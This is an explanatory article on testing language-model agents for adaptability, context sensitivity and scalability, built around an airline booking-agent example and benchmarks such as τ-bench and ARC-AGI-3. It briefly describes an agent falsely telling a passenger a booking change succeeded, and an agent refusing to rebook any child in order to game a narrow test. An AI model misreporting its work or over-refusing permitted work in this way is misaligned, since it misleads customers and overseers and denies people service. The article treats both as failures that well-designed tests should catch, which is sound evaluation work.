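# Testing language models for adaptability, context sensitivity and performance at production scale

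## What capability tests leave out

Companies now connect language models to databases and payment systems and let them do work for customers and staff. Before doing so, they need evidence that the system can handle the work. Most published evidence comes from capability tests, which score one skill at a time on fixed, separate questions. These tests give little information about whether a system in use will adapt to rules and tools that are new to it, act on the details of each case, and keep working as the number of cases grows.

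### How a capability test works

Someone writes a set of questions and an answer key. The model receives each question once, in one wording, and a program marks the answer right or wrong. The score is the share of right answers. With m questions, and x_j equal to 1 if the answer to question j is right and 0 if it is wrong:

score = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_m) / m

One capability test, MMLU, is a multiple-choice exam with thousands of questions on academic and professional subjects. In another, HumanEval, the model writes short programs, which are then run to see whether they work.

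NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary of work at the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. A model that answers 45 of 50 questions correctly has a benchmark accuracy of 90%. If the 50 are a random draw from a larger pool, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or about 4.2 percentage points, and the accuracy over the whole pool probably lies between 82% and 98%. Adding more questions from the same pool would narrow that range but would not measure performance on other kinds of questions.

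Testing a model once on each question, in one wording, also fails to show how consistently it succeeds across wordings. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and Saha (2026) gave more than twenty models the same questions in several equivalent wordings. In about half of the pairs of models with nearly equal averages, which model did better depended on whether a model had to succeed in at least one of five wordings or in all five.

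### Model, harness and agent

A model on its own only produces text. It needs a harness to change anything in the world, which is the software that gives the model tools, carries its notes or history forward and runs its actions. Many researchers call the harness a scaffold. An agent is a model in a harness that takes several actions toward a goal. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions.

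A model's score does not carry over reliably from one scaffold to another. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) tested three leading models with four scaffolds. One scaffold, whose prompt explicitly asked for help with verifying answers, raised one model's score for verification support to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another model. Scores also depend on the test settings. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that most agent evaluations still report a single number, which doesn't show how much computing the agent could use before it had to stop.

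Suppose an airline wants an agent to change bookings for passengers who write to it in a chat window. The agent can look up a reservation, search for flights, read the fare rules, charge a card and write a new itinerary to the database. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn et al., 2024) tests much the same job, with 500 customers, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and a written policy for the agent to follow.

A capability test for the airline might ask 50 questions such as "which fee applies to this ticket?" An outcome-oriented test checks whether a user or organisation gets the result it needs under realistic conditions, and here that result is recorded in the database. An agent can tell a passenger that the change went through when no new reservation exists, so Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide for developers, defines the outcome as the final state of the environment, not the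 agent's closing message. In Yao and colleagues' test, which also uses the final state, a second language model plays the passenger. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent gave the passenger the necessary information.

Realistic conditions are the harder part of the definition to meet. *τ-bench* checks outcomes carefully, but all 50 of its airline tasks use the same policy document and its scoring rule doesn't account for waiting time, so these tasks don't test how a model handles new rules or heavy traffic.

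### Three properties in measurable form

Adaptability is how well a system performs on rules, tools or facts it has not met before, and how much it improves with experience of them. These two abilities need to be measured separately. Suppose the airline introduces a new type of fare. To measure adaptation within one task, the tester compares the agent's success rate on its first requests under the new fare with its rate on matched requests under a familiar one. If the rate is 90% under the familiar fare and 70% under the new one, novelty lowered it by 20 percentage points. To measure improvement over many tasks, the tester has the agent work through 200 requests under the new fare, keeping its notes, and compares its success rate on the last 50 with its rate on the first 50. An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, it might read the new rule correctly every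 time but never learn that the payment tool rejects a certain kind of card.

*Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler figure: the success rate with a few worked examples in the prompt minus the rate without them. A rise from 60% to 85% gives an "adaptability delta" of 25 points. The formula is easy to apply, but it measures the gain from examples a person has already chosen, and an agent that starts at 95% can never gain more than 5 points. The company behind the proposal tested it on 3,000 synthetic task outcomes, so the results are not evidence about real agents.

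Software engineers define adaptability differently. *Flexibility*, a summary of definitions from the ISO/IEC 25010 software quality standard, describes it as the degree to which people can adapt a product to different hardware, software or surroundings. For an agent, it matters how much of that work the system does itself.

Context sensitivity means changing the response when a relevant detail of the situation changes, and not when an irrelevant one does. To test it, the tester writes pairs of requests that differ in a single detail. In some pairs the detail matters, such as whether the passenger is 11 or 41 years old, and the tester measures the share of pairs in which the agent responds correctly to both versions. In others the detail is irrelevant, such as whether the passenger writes curtly or politely, and the tester measures the share in which the outcome stays the same. A tester who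 uses only the first kind of pair will reward an agent that calls a supervisor whenever a request is unusual. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search. Its team had to test both queries that need a search, such as the weather, and queries that don't, such as who founded Apple, because correcting a tendency to search too little tended to make the model search too much, and vice versa.

Scalability means keeping quality, speed and cost acceptable as the number of tasks, users or agents grows. The ISO definition covers growing and shrinking workloads, which is scaling by volume. To test this, the tester raises the number of requests per minute and records how many still end correctly and on time. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Benchmark* that not all evaluation toolkits test speed and efficiency, so a team may have to build these tests itself.

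Adding agents brings other faults. For example, two agents can promise the last seat on a flight to different passengers, which a test with one agent will never show. The amount of human checking also needs its own measurement. If the airline's agent makes 2,000 changes a day and staff review one in twenty at three minutes each, the reviews take five hours a day. At 20,000 changes, they take fifty hours. AlShikh and colleagues measure independence as 1 minus the number of human interventions divided by the number of steps, so 5 interventions in 50 steps give 0.9. That score can stay at 0.9 while staff hours grow tenfold.

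### Three ways to score 90% and fail

Suppose the airline's agent answers 45 of the 50 test questions correctly, and the airline puts it to work.

In June the airline starts allowing passengers to change its cheapest tickets for a fee. It updates the policy file, but the agent's prompt still contains worked examples from the spring, and the agent follows those. If 30% of requests involve these tickets and the agent handles only 10% of them correctly, its overall success rate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10%, or 66%. The old test still gives 90% because its answer key also dates from the spring.

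The next failure concerns an 11-year-old girl travelling alone. Her flight is cancelled, and the agent rebooks her on an itinerary with a late connection in another city, which the airline forbids for unaccompanied children. The model answers correctly when asked directly whether such a child may take a connecting flight. In the live case, nobody asks, and the agent does not act on her age, which appears only as a date of birth in the booking record. If one request in 200 concerns an unaccompanied child, a random set of 50 questions has a 78% chance of containing none. If it contains one, a wrong answer lowers the score by two percentage points. At 2,000 changes a day, the airline handles about ten such children daily.

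Then a storm closes a large airport. The system can finish 10 changes a minute, which is enough on an ordinary day, but 40 requests now arrive every minute. After five minutes, 150 passengers are waiting, and the last of them faces a 15-minute wait. If chat sessions expire after 15 minutes, the system can process at most a quarter of new requests, and it gets 90% of those right. The test could not reveal this problem because its questions ran on idle servers.

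All three failures can occur even when a score of 90% is correct. The mistake was inferring from the score how well the model would do the job, which raises questions of construct validity (whether a test measures the property it is said to measure) and predictive validity (whether its score predicts a later real-world result).

### The case for capability tests

Capability tests are still useful. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) argues for a different way of evaluating agents but acknowledges that fixed benchmarks are standardized, repeatable and easy to compare. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* notes that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources, though they cannot meet every objective. Outcome-oriented tests are harder to standardize, repeat and compare, and they require more time, expertise or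 resources.

Cost is the clearest example. Testers can drastically shorten a set of fixed questions because a few well-chosen ones provide most of the information. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a version of MMLU cut from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%, and another suite that used 100 to 200 times less computing while leaving the ranking of models nearly unchanged. The best comparable reduction for agent tests is 2 to 3.5 times, because each task is a long series of actions. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one run of a demanding software benchmark at more than $2,200 for the most expensive model it lists, and developers rerun the benchmark after each change to the prompt, harness or model.

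The computing bill is probably not the obstacle for the airline. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports a median cost of $22 for one run of the *τ-bench* airline tasks, or $0.44 a task. Labour is likely to cost more. Yao and colleagues had to rewrite each passenger's instructions, run the agent, read the conversation and rewrite again until only one final database state could be correct.

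Tests that involve a conversation are harder to repeat. A fixed question stays the same between runs, so a lower score points to a change in the model or random variation in its answers. In a conversation, the simulated user words the request differently each time, and the agent's early choices affect the rest of the exchange. Testers therefore need several runs per task to detect the same change in the model, which multiplies the cost.

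Models are also easier to compare when they all get the same items and little else varies, but with agents the scaffold varies too. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, examined nine agent benchmarks and found only two on which anyone had previously run four or more of their chosen models with the same scaffold. Ndzomga's results suggest that agents can still be ranked when the scaffold changes. When he used a subset of tasks to predict full scores for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, the rank correlation was at least 0.90, but the share of variation in scores that the predictions explained fell from 0.90 to 0.65. An airline could still use such predictions to choose between two agents, but it would need accurate scores to decide whether 90% is good enough to go live.

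*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) explains that fixed questions can't distinguish models of quite different ability once they all score near 100%. A leaderboard is still a sensible way to draw up a shortlist, and *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) assumes that a team has already drawn one up this way before it tests the remaining models inside its own application.

The main drawback of testing outcomes rather than separate capabilities is that failures are harder to diagnose. Separate tests can establish whether a model picks the right tool, fills in the right parameters and reads a fare table correctly, so a developer can see from a low score where to work. A wrong entry in the database shows only that something failed along the way. Mohammadi and colleagues report the same criticism of task completion as a measure, but still treat it as essential. Developers can recover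 the detail from the agent's logs, though this takes extra work. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to help inspect their logs and found agents that had booked flights with the wrong credit card.

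## Stating what the test must predict

Whether 90% is good enough depends on what the airline will let the agent do. If staff approve every change before it takes effect, they lose a few minutes on each wrong one. If the agent charges cards on its own, a 10% error rate means 200 wrong bookings in a day of 2,000 changes. Before choosing any tasks, the tester therefore needs to write down what the score should predict and which decision depends on it. Testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union recommend this order in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Evaluators often skip this step. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on a NIST research blog, says that many evaluations of AI systems do not make clear what they measured.

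### Writing the claim

A usable claim names the system, its users, the conditions, the result and the decision. For the airline it might look like this:

| Part | The airline's claim |
|---|---|
| System | Release 12 of the booking agent, with the model version, prompt, tools, memory settings and chat window that passengers will use |
| Users | Passengers who write in to change a booking, with the same mix of requests as last quarter |
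| Conditions | The fare rules in force that day, and up to 40 requests a minute |
| Result | At least 95% of requests end within 15 minutes with the correct booking and charge in the database, and at most 1 in 1,000 ends with a refund that the fare rules forbid |
| Decision | If both limits hold, the agent changes bookings without staff approval. Otherwise staff approve each change |

The numbers in the claim determine how large the test must be. An agent that handles 97% of 280 requests correctly has a 95% confidence interval of about 95% to 99%, which just meets the first limit. Testing the refund limit takes far more requests. If an agent issues no forbidden refund in n independent requests, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 50 requests, that is 5.8%. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 requests with no forbidden refund.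 An airline that cannot run that many could have the payment tool block such refunds and test the tool instead.

The mix of requests can change which agent looks better. Suppose agent A handles 95% of ordinary changes correctly but only 60% of changes after a cancelled flight, while agent B manages 88% and 80%. When ordinary changes make up 80% of requests, A leads 88% to 86.4%. In a storm week, when they make up 40%, B leads 83.2% to 74%. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) proposes calculating how far the mix would have to shift before the leader changes. In this example, a shift of about six percentage points would be enough, because A leads only while ordinary changes make up more than about 74% of requests.

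If the airline is choosing between two agents, the claim also needs a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. Huang used a two-point margin to compare the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software repairs. In 39 of the 45 pairs, the difference was too small or too uncertain to name a winner, and in one more the answer depended on how he weighted the tasks. The other five pairs had a stable winner, but none did after he corrected for making 45 comparisons at once.

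### Content, construct and predictive validity

The same score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score is reasonable evidence that it can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, because that claim covers far more than the test did. The paper concludes that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the tester measured. The airline's 50-question test is likewise much stronger evidence that the agent can answer questions about fare rules than that it can change bookings without approval.

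Content validity is the degree to which the tasks cover the whole job. The airline can check it by listing the kinds of request in last quarter's records and counting how many test tasks fall under each. A random sample can easily miss rare kinds, such as requests about unaccompanied children, which make up 1 in 200. The tester can write 40 tasks about these children, report the success rate on them separately, and give them a weight of 1 in 200 in the overall score to match their share of the work.

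A test can lack construct validity even when it includes every kind of request. Suppose it is meant to measure whether the agent accounts for a passenger's age, but the scoring program accepts dates in only one format. An agent that accounts for the age and picks the right flight but writes the date in another format gets no credit, so the score partly measures formatting. A score can also be too high. If the tester counts only violations of the child policy, an agent that refuses to rebook any child gets a perfect score. Requiring a permitted new flight in the database would catch this.

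Predictive validity is how well test scores predict later results, so the tester can check it only by comparing the two. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, want leaderboards to rank agents by how well their test results carry over to new situations. They cite a competition among 149 teams building agents for industrial maintenance, in which the organisers ranked entries on public tasks and again on hidden ones. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. For planning, the correlation across 20 teams was 0.69, although average scores fell by 11.3 points on the hidden tasks. For carrying out the plans it was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the plausible range runs from −0.64 to 0.45, so that figure is weak evidence. The hidden tasks were also a test, so neither correlation shows how well results before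 launch predict results after it. Keller and colleagues list that as an open research question, and answering it for one product takes a field trial.

A test can predict well without measuring what its name suggests. Stronger models tend to do better at most things, so a quiz on fare rules might rank five models in the same order as their later performance with passengers. The airline could use the quiz to choose among those models, but not between two prompts for the same model, because both versions may score equally well on the quiz and differ only in whether they look up the passenger's age.

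### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Researchers who publish benchmarks often leave these questions open. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started from 46,114 papers presented at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts reviewed those by hand and kept 445. They answered 21 questions about each paper, covering what the designers wanted to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

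Of the papers, 78.2% defined the property they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Convenience sampling (taking whatever data are easy to get) was the only source of tasks in 12.3% and one of several in another 27.0%. Only 16.0% of the papers used statistical tests or estimated uncertainty when comparing results, and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

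The paper's detailed counts list only 23 benchmarks that included a comparison with a more realistic setting, the closest figure it gives to a measure of predictive validity. The paper reports this share as 31.2%, but that percentage seems to include another 119 benchmarks that the reviewers judged realistic in themselves. Neither applied to 308 benchmarks.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The sample also excludes papers only about technical matters such as speed or energy use, and benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It therefore has little bearing on tests of performance at production volume.

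Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist:

- Define the property, state what the definition leaves out, and measure its parts separately.
- Keep unrelated difficulties, such as a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
- Choose tasks that represent the whole range of the job.
- Explain the limits of any dataset taken from earlier work.
- Check whether models may have seen the tasks in training, and keep some tasks private.
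- Report the uncertainty of scores and use statistical methods to compare models.
- Study the errors to see whether they come from the property itself or from something else.
- Give reasons for believing that the test is a valid measure.

They do not expect any benchmark to satisfy every item, and suggest that designers explain the ones they skip. Their example of a reused dataset is an exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model that passes may still fail with larger ones. An airline that copies its test from the staff training manual could have the same problem if every booking in the manual has one passenger and a round-number fare.

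### When a score is enough for a decision

A precise score from a well-made test can still leave the decision open. Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, give an exact condition for when it does not. Put all systems with the same test evidence into one group. The test is sufficient for a decision only if, within every group, all the systems call for the same decision. If E(s) is the evidence about system s and D(s) is the right decision about it, there must be a rule φ such that

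D(s) = φ(E(s)) for every system s

Suppose the airline is considering a more cautious launch, in which staff take over any request the agent cannot finish. It would accept a success rate of 80% for this, provided that the agent does not issue wrong refunds. Four agents each complete 80 of 100 test requests:

| Agent | Score | The other 20 requests | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Hands all 20 to staff | Launch |
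| B | 80% | Hands over 20, some only after a long exchange | Launch |
| C | 80% | Hands over 8 and issues 12 wrong refunds | Reject |
| D | 80% | Hands over 15 and issues 5 wrong refunds | Reject |

If the tester reports only the score, all four agents fall into one group, and any rule based on the score is wrong about two of them. Running 10,000 requests would measure each agent's 80% more precisely but wouldn't separate the agents, and neither would an error bar or any other figure calculated from the score alone. Adding the number of wrong refunds splits the agents into groups, and all the agents in a group call for the same decision. The refunds are already in the test database, but the tester lost that information by reducing each run to right or wrong. If the 100 requests had given the agents no occasion to pay a refund, the tester would have to write new requests.

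Mansouri and Arai also calculate that an extra measurement is worth paying for if its total cost, across all the candidates measured, is less than the total cost of the wrong decisions it avoids. Two of the airline's four agents would be a mistake to launch. Checking all four for wrong refunds avoids both mistakes, so the airline should be willing to spend up to half the cost of a bad launch on each check.

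The two researchers built a simulation to see how misleading good benchmark results can be. Each simulated candidate had several characteristics. The benchmark measured some of them, while the result in deployment also depended on others. A standard statistical method gave each candidate a range that should contain its true value 95% of the time. The ranges contained 94.98% of the true values for the quantity that the benchmark measured, but only 10.07% of those for the deployment result. When the researchers calibrated the ranges on deployment data, that share rose to 94.42%, so the method itself worked. Even without any error in the benchmark, its results settled the decision for only 45.4% of candidates in the hardest setting.

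In these controlled spaces, the researchers set how much of the deployment result the benchmark would miss, so the fall to 10.07% does not estimate what happens with language agents. Their audits of real data cover toxicology, materials science and small image classifiers. In one materials database, they used predictions of another property to decide whether each material's band gap (an electronic property) was large enough, and 20.3% of the decisions were wrong. The error rate fell to 0.128% when they decided only the clear cases this way and measured the band gap in the rest. But only 2.46% of cases were clear, so nearly all of the improvement came from measuring the band gap directly.

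Whether a test meets the condition also depends on how finely the tester groups the evidence. In another materials dataset, the benchmark settled the decision for 0% of candidates when the researchers used 20 broad groups, and for about 25% when they compared each candidate with its ten nearest neighbours. Agents are an extreme case because no two produce identical transcripts. If the evidence includes whole transcripts, each agent is alone in its group and any test passes. The airline has only a few agents to compare, so it will get more from the condition when planning a test, by looking for two agents that could get the same result but deserve different decisions.

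### Testing the system that will go live

The first row of the airline's claim describes a complete agent. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, explain why this has to be explicit. If two models score 62 and 58 in the same harness, the difference is evidence about the models, at least in that harness. If each model runs in a harness its developers tuned for it, the difference is evidence about two complete agents, and nobody can tell how much of it comes from the model. A shared harness suits a company choosing a model to build on, but an airline about to launch needs results for its complete agent.

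Small parts of the harness can decide whether a task succeeds. When a conversation gets too long for the model to take in, the harness has to shorten it, and if the passenger's date of birth is dropped, the agent can no longer use it. Some harnesses repair a badly formed tool call that others reject. A provider's content filter may block a request before the model receives it, and a tester who records only final answers will count that as the model's failure. The harness also affects scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games.

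Scores can change even when the only known difference is how a request reaches the model. Developers usually test models through an API, which lets one program call another, while most people use a chat website or app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes for seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems between March and May 2026. They sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks through both routes, five times each and within seconds of one another. Every chat request started in a fresh browser session with memory off. They also switched off tools such as web search, or told the model not to search if they couldn't switch it off.

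Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chat interface, with gaps of 1.9 to 4.6 points across the seven systems. Answers were also more consistent through the API. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time through the chat interface. Gaps on some individual tests were much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points higher through the API on a test of whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story, and GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points higher through the API on a test of common-sense reading.

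The systems' ranking also changed. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the chat interface (90.8% to 93.9%). Across the nine benchmarks, the rank correlation between API and chat interface averaged 0.52. It was 0.96 on a benchmark where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, and 0.11 on one where they all fell between 92% and 96%. So large differences between systems were largely preserved, and much of the reordering occurred among systems with nearly equal scores.

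Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chat results by changing the API settings. Providers add hidden instructions to chat requests, and versions of these circulate publicly. Adding them to API requests lowered consistency to about the level of the chat interface, but the typical accuracy gap, in either direction, only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the settings that control randomness made no significant difference to accuracy. The cause of the gap remains unknown, partly because the researchers could not confirm that both routes used exactly the same version of each model. They also tested only one subscription level per provider and used standard benchmark questions, which are unlike most real chats.

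The airline's agent calls its model through an API, so its accuracy may not drop by the same 3.4 points. But the airline puts its own chat window, filters and instructions between the passenger and the model, and these could have a similar effect. If they lowered accuracy by the same amount, 68 more of the 2,000 daily changes would fail, and an agent that scored 97% in a test of the API alone would drop to 93.6%, below the airline's limit. Testers should send their requests through the chat window that passengers will use.

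Testers should also keep the live prompt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science allows evaluators to adapt prompts to each model when they are measuring the most it can do, but advises them to stay close to real use when assessing a customer-facing product. If a tester improves the prompt for the test, the claim should cover the improved version only if the airline adopts it. If the airline edits the prompt or the provider replaces the model after launch, the existing score applies only to the earlier release, and the new one needs its own test.

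## Testing adaptation to an unfamiliar task

The airline's claim covers whatever fare rules are in force on the day, including some that do not exist yet. To find out how the agent will handle new rules, the tester has to give it something unfamiliar. An agent can learn new rules by trial and error or by reading a document that states them. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning by trial and error, using puzzle games without instructions. Tencent's CL-bench tests learning from long documents whose content is invented, altered or little known. Neither involves airlines, but a tester can copy both designs.

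### Discovering the rules by acting

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions for AI researchers, released the ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026. Its *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them as having no instructions, rules or stated goals. On each turn the model receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and chooses one action: a key, an undo or a click on a cell. Nothing moves until it acts. The prompt explains how to send moves and states that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning.

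Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones require the agent to combine what it learned earlier. According to the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers assumed only knowledge they consider basic to people, such as that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so a model can't rely on what it has read about them.

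Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, also without instructions. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. Its statement that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people did.

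ARC Prize has released 25 public games, which only demonstrate the format, and keeps 110 private. It uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models and 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and have largely different mechanics, so practice on the public set should help little. A program can score 100% on the public games by replaying a person's moves. ARC Prize's official leaderboard never includes scores from the public games.

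### Squared efficiency, weights and caps

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. In a preview competition in 2025, the two best entries explored as many actions as they could in the hope of hitting on a winning combination, and a count of completed levels would not distinguish such a search from understanding. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the agent took, then

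level score = (h / a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so longer reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score. Official runs stop when the agent has used five times the baseline number of actions, so a completed level scores at least 4%.

Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, which add up to 15:

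game score = (1 × S_1 + 2 × S_2 + 3 × S_3 + 4 × S_4 + 5 × S_5) / 15

Here S_1 to S_5 are the level scores, with 0 for any level the agent did not complete. The game score also cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The overall result is the average of all the game scores.

| What the agent does | Calculation | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| Completes levels 1 to 4 with as many actions as the baseline | (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15 | 66.7% |
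| Completes levels 1 to 4 with twice as many | 0.25 × 10 / 15 | 16.7% |
| Completes all five with twice as many | 0.25 × 15 / 15 | 25% |
| Completes levels 1 to 4 with half as many | Limited to 10 / 15 | 66.7% |

The paper gives two different limits for a level score. In three places the text gives the limit as 115%, so that one unusually fast level can't distort the result. The formula applies the limit before squaring, as min(1.15, h/a)², which allows 132%. The 115% limit probably applies, because the text repeats it and min(1.15, (h/a)²) would produce it, but confirming this requires checking the scoring code. The choice affects agents that beat the baseline on some levels and fall short of it on others. If an agent scores 70% on level 4, reaches the maximum on level 5 and matches the baseline on the rest, its game score is 97% with the 115% limit and 100% with the 132% limit.

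### From under 1% to 99.9%

At release, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of four leading models, with 0.50% on the private games for commercial models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. A model that completed only the first of five levels in every game, using as many actions as the baseline, would have scored 6.7%. The models must therefore have failed most of these introductory levels or needed several times as many actions as people did.

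Later that year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the set. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its results in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work. The table shows the score at each setting for how much the model reasons, with the cost of the run to the nearest thousand dollars:

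| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could solve the games. The comparison somewhat favours the model, because participants earned a $5 bonus for each game they solved but nothing for solving it in few actions. Even so, Astra was clearly not relying on blind search, since it used only about half as many actions as the human baseline.

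### Which harness measures the model

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare providers' models on equal terms. It also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

This reflects a concern that a harness can contain a person's solution to the puzzle. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then ran the harnesses on the rest of the public set. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. These results show that the model could read the grid and send valid moves, but that the strategy did not carry over to every new game.

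That objection is weaker against the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's general features for managing long conversations. The standard harness discards reasoning the model has already done, so the model's score depends partly on how well it writes notes to itself. The standard harness also made the work slower and longer. Across the combinations of game and reasoning effort that Astra solved in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes) than the standard runs. But Provider Adapter results are harder to compare, because providers manage conversations differently and outsiders can't see the reasoning that the harness preserves.

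The model was the same, so the 36-point gap at maximum effort comes from the harness. The 62.7% score therefore understates what Astra can work out when it keeps its reasoning, and the 98.6% score measures Astra together with OpenAI's software. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now covers both harnesses. If the airline's chat software passes only the visible messages back to the model, the standard result is the better guide.

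ARC Prize does not claim Astra is an AGI. It says the games have a narrow format, with fixed rules and goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world. Success on the games also doesn't carry over fully to other tests of discovery. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery in 80 separate worlds, GPT-6 Astra solved 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while none of the other seven agents solved more than 24.

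The airline can build a discovery test around its own tools. Suppose it introduces a payment tool that rejects any charge unless the agent has first put a hold on the seat, and the tool's description doesn't mention this. The tester gives the agent 40 requests in a copy of the booking system and clears the agent's notes after each one, so that it always meets the new tool for the first time. The tester also runs 40 matched requests with the old tool for comparison. Squared efficiency would be a poor score here because an extra flight search does almost no harm and a duplicate charge does a lot, so the tester should count harmful actions separately.

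### Telling discovery from application

If the agent completes only 22 of the 40 requests with the new tool, it may not have worked out the rule, or it may have worked it out but failed to use it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* by using a hidden grid. They assigned an unrelated word to each cell and showed the models the sequence of words along a random walk across the grid. The models then had to learn a rule such as "answer with the word two cells down" from a few examples and apply it to a new word.

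Internal measurements showed that four open models, all much smaller than today's leading ones, had encoded the layout of the grid. Yet the models applied the rule correctly only about 40% of the time on a 16-cell grid. When the prompt included every word's position on the grid, some exceeded 75%. Difficulty learning the rule from examples therefore can't fully explain the failures. Leading reasoning models of the time did better but were still unreliable.

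The airline can use the same control by adding one sentence about the seat hold to the tool's description. If the agent then completes 37 of 40 requests, it can follow the rule but doesn't reliably discover it, so better documentation solves the problem. If it still completes only 22, documentation will not help.

### Supplying the rules as text

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built Tencent's CL-bench to test whether a model can learn from a document and immediately apply what it learned. The benchmark has 1,899 tasks based on 500 contexts, each a document or collection of material. Contexts average about 10,000 tokens, and specialists spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. One context might be the legal system of a fictional country, with cases to decide, and another the manual for a new product.

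To make the knowledge new to models, the specialists invented some of it, altered real facts and documents, and took material from narrow fields and recent publications that models are unlikely to have learned in training. The context contains everything a model needs, so a wrong answer can't be explained by a failure to find information elsewhere.

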